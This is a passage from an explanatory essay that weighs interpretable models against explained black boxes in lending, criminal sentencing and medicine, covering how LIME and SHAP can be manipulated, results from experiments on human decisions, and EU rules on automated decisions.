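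Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map can still leave out what the network does with the highlighted pixels. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look nearly the same, so neither explains why the network would choose the dog. She also criticises the common practice of showing maps only for the correct class, which hides this problem. A developer can reveal it by comparing the maps for several classes.

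### Hiding a biased model

A bank that wants to hide discrimination can design its model to fool the explanation method. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cite several demonstrations from 2020 and 2021. One of them, by Slack and colleagues, exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Changing features at random often produces unlikely people, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The attack has three parts:

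1. A detector that separates real applicants from artificial ones.
2. A biased model, which decides about the real applicants.
3. A harmless model, which answers for the artificial ones.

LIME fits its explanation mostly to the artificial applicants, so it reports the features that the harmless model uses. A method that creates more realistic applicants would be harder to fool, but the bank could respond with a better detector.

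The bank may be able to change the explanation without cheating, by comparing the applicant with a different group. In the SHAP example, the missed payment got 0.675 and debt got 0.275 because only a tenth of applicants had missed a payment. If the bank compares the same woman with a group in which 90% have missed one, the missed payment gets 0.075 and debt gets 0.475. Both calculations are correct, and neither the model nor her application has changed.

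Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that better algorithms can't solve this problem, because it comes from a conflict of interest. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank whose customer might challenge its decision has a reason to choose the least revealing one, and many methods and settings to choose from. An outsider can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can run the model would usually learn more by testing its decisions directly, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in race.

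This objection has held up better than the one about random weights. Günther and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that a company can develop a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. They also cite another 2024 result showing that such explanations are hard to audit.

### When methods disagree

Honest users also get conflicting explanations. Günther and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 which found that different methods tend to give widely different results for the same prediction. This can happen without any error, as with the bank's model. SHAP rates the missed payment well above debt, because missed payments are rarer. LIME gives the two equal weight if it switches each on and off equally often. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision, could name either, since removing either is enough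 to get the loan.

The applicant therefore has to know what each method explains. If she wants to know how to get a loan, the counterfactual is the most useful, while SHAP shows how she differs from other applicants. Disagreement between the methods is worse when nobody has decided what the explanation is for, because then there is no way to choose between them.

Explanations can also differ from one model to another. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained five kinds of black box on them and computed the average SHAP values. In the true formula, recent credit inquiries counted most (37.5), followed by length of history (31.25), use of available credit (25) and late payments (24). The SHAP values ranked the first two features correctly for all five models but swapped the last two for two of them.

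Li presents this as evidence that no single explanation is reliable, but the swapped features are almost equally important in the true formula. The SHAP values may also describe each model correctly, since the models are not identical. The experiment is better evidence against treating an explanation of a model as a fact about borrowers. Li proposes having language models write a set of explanations and revise them until they help predict the outcome. Here, fidelity means closeness to the true pattern in the data, so it doesn't measure whether the explanations match a particular black box.

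### What a feature's share leaves open

People often read a SHAP value as advice. If debt counted heavily against an applicant, she may assume that paying some of it off would help. The formula doesn't support this, as a model with a single feature shows. The only share is then

Φ = (her predicted risk) − (average predicted risk).

If her risk is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, debt gets 0.4, whether a slightly smaller debt would lower her risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

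Bilodeau and colleagues proved general results of this kind in 2024. As Günther and colleagues summarise them, feature attributions often fail to test properties of the model when the model can take a general form. Calculating SHAP values more accurately would not fix this, because the problem remains when the values are exact. The applicant needs a different calculation, such as running the model again with a smaller debt.

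### When an explanation rules anything out

In a paper first posted in August 2025, Günther and colleagues give the most general account of what people can learn from local explanations. They start with a user who knows what class of model a bank uses and has seen one prediction. Many models in the class would have made that prediction, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, for some random sample of other applicants, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than all the models that fit the original prediction.

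This is a low bar, since ruling out one pattern is enough. Common methods still fail it when the class has no limit on complexity:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limited gradient that can't change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
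| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, functions that can't change too fast |

The proof for gradients changes any smooth model in a tiny region around one applicant. This can give the model any gradient at that applicant without changing its predictions for any finite list of other applicants, so the gradient gives no information about those predictions. If there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, the model must also change for nearby applicants, and the gradient then rules out some predictions for them.

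Two kinds of explanation do better. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision. The nearest counterfactual also helps, because anyone closer to the applicant than that point must get the same decision as she did. But practical software may not guarantee that an anchor has no exceptions or that a counterfactual is the nearest one. Counterfactual software, for example, usually searches by trial and error and may miss the nearest point.

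Rudin's fidelity argument doesn't distinguish an explanation's accuracy about one prediction from what it reveals about others, but the result for additive models shows that they differ. For these models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, as the value of the feature's curve for the applicant minus the curve's average. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the curves can have any number of steps, so the explanation reveals nothing about anyone else's prediction. That may be enough for a judge checking one defendant's sentence, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination across many people.

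Every real model has a finite size, so the negative results don't apply directly to a bank that discloses a limit on its model's size. But the limit can be too high to help. A decision tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses a sample large enough to fill all of them. The results also cover only tabular data.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, and they regard their theorems as proof of one version of this conjecture. Their argument supports Rudin better than the example of 90% agreement does, because it doesn't require an explanation to reproduce the whole model. It also suggests that the bank could repair its explanations by publishing a guarantee with each one, for example that the predicted risk never changes by more than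 a stated amount when income changes by 1,000. The most direct way to ensure that the guarantee holds is to impose it as a hard constraint during training.

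## When an explained black box may be used instead

Rudin also objects to explained black boxes because of the practical problems they create for judges, doctors and customers, who have to work with a model they can't read. These problems would remain even if every explanation were accurate.

### Practical objections and replies

A judge often knows things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know this. She argues that if the score is a black box, judges can't easily work out how much an extra fact should raise or lower the risk.

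A judge can adjust a risk score for a further fact without knowing the whole formula. Suppose a black box puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Among people with that score, the further fact is twice as common in those who reoffend as in those who don't. The odds double to 2 to 4, so the risk rises to 33%. The judge needs reliable percentages, a list of the score's inputs (to avoid counting the fact twice) and an estimate of how strongly the fact predicts reoffending. A seller could supply the first two without revealing the formula, and the judge would need another source for the third even if the score were fully transparent.

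A transparent score is still better when a recorded fact is misleading. If a defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital, the judge can subtract the points for the missed date. With a black box, she would have to change the entry and rerun the model, which she may not have access to.

Explaining a black box also leaves developers with two models to troubleshoot, the black box and the explanation model, since a fault in either can produce a strange explanation. Rudin's example of a hidden fault comes from a network that Zech and colleagues studied, which was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Yet Rudin accepts that an explanation method would have exposed this fault too.

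Developers can treat an explanation as a clue and then test the black box itself. If a heat map highlights a word printed on an image, they can cover that word on 1,000 images and count how many predictions change. The count doesn't depend on the heat map being correct. Faults that nobody suspects are harder to find. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge a 2022 study which found that explanations may fail to reveal unsuspected misleading patterns.

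Rudin and colleagues also argue that a plausible explanation gives a black box unearned authority and discourages people from looking for an equally accurate interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues cite two studies that bear on the claim about authority. In a 2019 experiment, empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In a 2023 study, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to follow the machine uncritically.

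However, interpretable models can have a similar effect. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a simple model's coefficients often corrected its worst mistake less than people who didn't see them. Part of the remedy is to change how people receive advice, for example by making a doctor wait 30 seconds or record her own judgement first, and this isn't a reason to look for an interpretable model.

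Rudin sees profit as the hardest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could work out the predictions themselves. The company also suffers little when a prediction is wrong. An error in a complicated score may keep a prisoner in jail for extra years, while the seller loses nothing. Rudin compares this with credit rating agencies' position before the 2008 financial crisis.

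Defenders of secret models argue that the income from them pays for new ones. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated dangerously polluted air as good. Rudin concedes that the company might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to publish its models. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. That would probably suit a recidivism score better than an air-quality service that needs constant updates. The objection to secret models is also more about secrecy than complexity, because a hospital could insist on a complicated model whose code is open.

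Sellers sometimes add that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that improving a well-designed score should mean real improvement, so someone who raises her credit score should also become a better borrower. This argument holds for features that affect repayment, such as debt. But if a bank's model used the time of day people apply, applicants could change that without becoming more likely to repay. Experts could exclude such features with a constraint, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

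### Inexact explanations in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does. They argue that these explanations can still improve a doctor's functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how the system will behave. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this can better judge how much to rely on the output, and can explain her own decision to the patient.

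Explanations can also improve diagnoses. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. With heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the black box's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones.

An explanation alone can't show that a diagnosis is right. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining an explanation with other information, such as the system's test results, its training data and the cases it is known to handle badly. They object to treating the black box problem as one problem with one solution. A doctor may need to justify a decision, detect discrimination or settle a disagreement with the machine, and an explanation may help with one of these but not the others.

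This is a good reply to people who think inexact explanations are useless, but a weaker one to Rudin, because it compares an explained black box with an unexplained one. If an equally accurate interpretable model exists, the doctor can have the same benefits without relying on an approximate explanation.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts give inexact explanations. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and put together her reasons afterwards, and these may not match what happened in her brain. Patients rely on such explanations anyway, so Hatherley and colleagues ask why machines should be held to a higher standard. They concede that insincere reasons are a poor guide to action. If a manager says he rejected a proposal because of the budget, but really fears for his own role, finding the money won't change his mind.

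Colleagues can question a radiologist for years, however, and she has a reputation to lose. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations build trust only in such lasting exchanges, because otherwise the person explaining has no reason to be truthful. A hospital may also be able to replace its network with an interpretable model, which it can't do with a radiologist's brain. But Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that machines have an advantage, because researchers can examine a network's internal states far more systematically than a person's.

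### Proven performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Patients judge surgeons mainly by their training and results. By the same reasoning, a hospital could accept a black box without an explanation if good trials showed that it worked.

The underlying idea is reliabilism, the philosophical view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can state the reasons. Oh draws on a version by Juan Durán, who looks for signs of reliability in how developers build and maintain an algorithm, how experts use and assess it, and whether scientific communities accept it.

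The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, which many black boxes don't meet. Rudin and colleagues report that fertility clinics choose embryos with black boxes that have never gone through a randomised trial. They also describe a model whose AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose the AUC is 0.6 for embryos that doctors find hard to judge. If the developers double the number of failures by adding hopeless embryos, all of which the model ranks last, the AUC rises to 0.8, even though the model is no better at the choices that doctors need help with.

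Unlike a drug, which stays the same from one hospital to the next, a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A hospital would therefore have to keep monitoring a black box even after a successful trial.

Rudin and colleagues reject the familiar choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They say patients won't face this choice once someone builds an interpretable robot. But a patient who needs an operation before then would still have good reason to prefer the more accurate robot.

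### Explanations as scientific idealisations

Oh defends post-hoc explanations as a tool for science. Scientists often learn from models that are not strictly true, such as a pendulum without friction. Under the standard Oh calls "bounded factivity", an explanation may simplify if researchers acknowledge where it departs from the truth and test the claims they draw from it.

Oh's main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue than on beta cells, the traditional focus of research on the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue themselves and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, islets (clusters of hormone-producing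 cells) were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Because they measured this directly, the finding does not depend on whether the explanation described the network correctly.

Oh also applies Rudin's fidelity argument to interpretable models, which are themselves only approximations of the world. If a scientist can learn about a disease from a linear model that isn't exactly right, she can also learn from an inexact explanation of a network.

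That works when she wants to understand the disease. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, which no measurement of borrowers in general can show. Oh limits the defence to openly accessible models used in science and leaves ethical obligations aside. Oh also admits to relying on a single case study and offering no measurable test of when an explanation is good enough.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

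Recent experiments offer only limited support for explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) brings together 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people made 50,390 decisions with explained advice. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone. Combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and it raised the dermatologists' accuracy by three percentage points. Combining judgements did worse than explained advice for fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so their judgements added little.

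In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, the explanation did not help them catch the error, and their accuracy stayed at 33.67%. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04% after the explanation.

Persuasive explanations may even do harm. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade.

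*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. Explanations could add substantially more in one task than in the other. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

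*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains explanations on people's decisions. People had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. With five other kinds of explanation, they correctly identified at most 50% of the AI-written texts. With the trained explanations, they identified 60.8%, and their overall accuracy was 63.8%. Training on a language model's decisions instead gave results more than eight points worse. The model was a poor substitute for people because, with ordinary explanations, it was right 76.4% of the time while they were close to chance.

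This supports the claim that developers can make explanations more useful without making them more faithful to how a model works. A seller could misuse the same method to train explanations that make people accept its product's decisions.

The studies of radiologists and dermatologists had different results, although both groups were reading medical images. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations will help, and should test its own staff with and without them. The studies also don't show whether an interpretable model would have helped more.

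### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing. This is true of scientists and, to a degree, of doctors who work with a supplier on a diagnostic tool. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial setting.

Their experiments show how much choice the bank has. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank could give the applicant whichever looked most innocent. It could also change the explanations by changing the model. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations for the same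 prediction could differ. Since the bank can defend all these choices as reasonable, an examiner would struggle to prove manipulation.

Rudin adds that even an honest bank may not know which counterfactual to offer. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and another to get a better-paid job, and either task may prove harder than expected. With a short scoring system, applicants can work out all their options themselves.

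The same product can appear in both settings. A supplier that wants to sell its network to a hospital has a reason to show the most reassuring explanations, and the hospital should treat them as a bank's customer would treat the bank's explanations. After the sale, the supplier and the hospital's doctors both want correct diagnoses.

Interpretable models may also be open to manipulation, and Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how they perform in adversarial settings. A bank could choose the most innocent-looking scoring system from many that are equally accurate. But the applicant could still check that the published points add up to a refusal.

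### Rudin's two proposed rules

Rudin first proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway could be held accountable, and Rudin suggests treating the sale as a form of false advertising. She expects the rule to bar secret recidivism scores and possibly credit scores, but warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

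A regulator would first have to decide how thoroughly a company must search for an interpretable alternative. Nobody can search every possible model, so a company could say truthfully that it had found none after hardly looking. The regulator would also have to set a margin for "the same level of performance", such as one percentage point, and require a test large enough to detect it. Finally, it would need a definition of "interpretable" for each domain, because Rudin's general definition has no threshold and a company could otherwise satisfy the rule with an additive model that has 65 heat maps.

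Her second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Customers could then decide whether the extra accuracy was worth it, and organisations would at least have to try interpretable methods.

This rule is easier to apply but easy to evade. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune rival methods badly, and a seller would have even more reason to. On the Monk 2 data, for example, the seller could report only the accuracy of CART's tree and leave out the better optimised tree. A regulator could make this harder by naming the methods that companies must try, or by letting independent modellers compete on the same data where privacy allows.

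### European law in late 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Rudin wrote in 2019, it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

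A ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU in February 2025 partly settled this. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a machine-translated title in which "must not" means "need not". *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice, but it need not disclose its algorithm.

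An explanation that only imitates a model's outputs would have trouble meeting that standard. But the Court also indicated that it might be enough to tell a customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a bank may still have many explanations to choose from.

If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further disputes about when and how this should happen. The procedure still lets an independent body examine the information behind the explanation.

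The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. These systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The Act doesn't ban black boxes from high-risk uses. Bordt and colleagues, who analysed the 2021 draft, thought that the draft probably required transparency but not a full explanation.

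Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the duties in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes only bought time.

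| Rule | Must the model be interpretable? | Must anyone compare it with an interpretable model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's first proposal | Yes, if an equally accurate one exists | Yes | Not law |
| Rudin's second proposal | No | Yes, and publish the result | Not law |
| GDPR | No, but people can demand an explanation | No | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | No, but users must be able to interpret the output | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

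The GDPR may change as well. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on amendments in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. For now, European law does not require a bank to find out whether a ten-line score would predict as well as its black box.

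### A decision procedure

An organisation can hold itself to a stricter standard than the law. It could proceed as follows:

1. Ask how much harm a wrong prediction would do. If it would do little, use whichever model works best.
2. If the stakes are high, ask whether a person can check each output and correct it in time. If so, a black box is acceptable. Test the staff with and without explanations, and keep the explanations only if they improve decisions.
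3. If nobody can reliably check the outputs, have a skilled modeller build the best interpretable model available and test both models on the same new cases. Decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, for example five missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Use the interpretable model unless the black box is clearly ahead by more than that.
4. If the black box is clearly ahead, ask whether its owner gains when people accept its decisions. If so, ignore the owner's explanations and have an independent examiner test the model directly. If the owner refuses, don't use it.
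5. Before relying on the black box, require the kind of evidence that a new drug would need, and keep monitoring the results.

Here is how this might work for five decisions:

| Decision | Can a person check the output? | Accuracy gap | Conflict of interest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the heart on a scan | Yes, a doctor can redraw it | Doesn't matter | Little | Black box |
| Finding lung lesions | Partly, a radiologist also reads the X-ray | Has to be measured | Mainly at the time of sale | Explained black box, if clearly ahead |
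| Granting a loan | Not until years later | Usually small | Strong | Interpretable model |
| Predicting reoffending | Not until years later | None found between COMPAS and a short rule list | Strong | Interpretable model |
| Choosing an embryo | No | Unknown | Clinics sell the treatment | No black box without a trial |

The embryo case is the hardest because a clinic never learns what would have become of the embryos it rejected, so even years of records can't show whether the model chose well. To find out, the clinic would have to randomly assign patients to have their embryos selected with the black box, with an interpretable model, or by embryologists alone, then compare how many in each group had a child.
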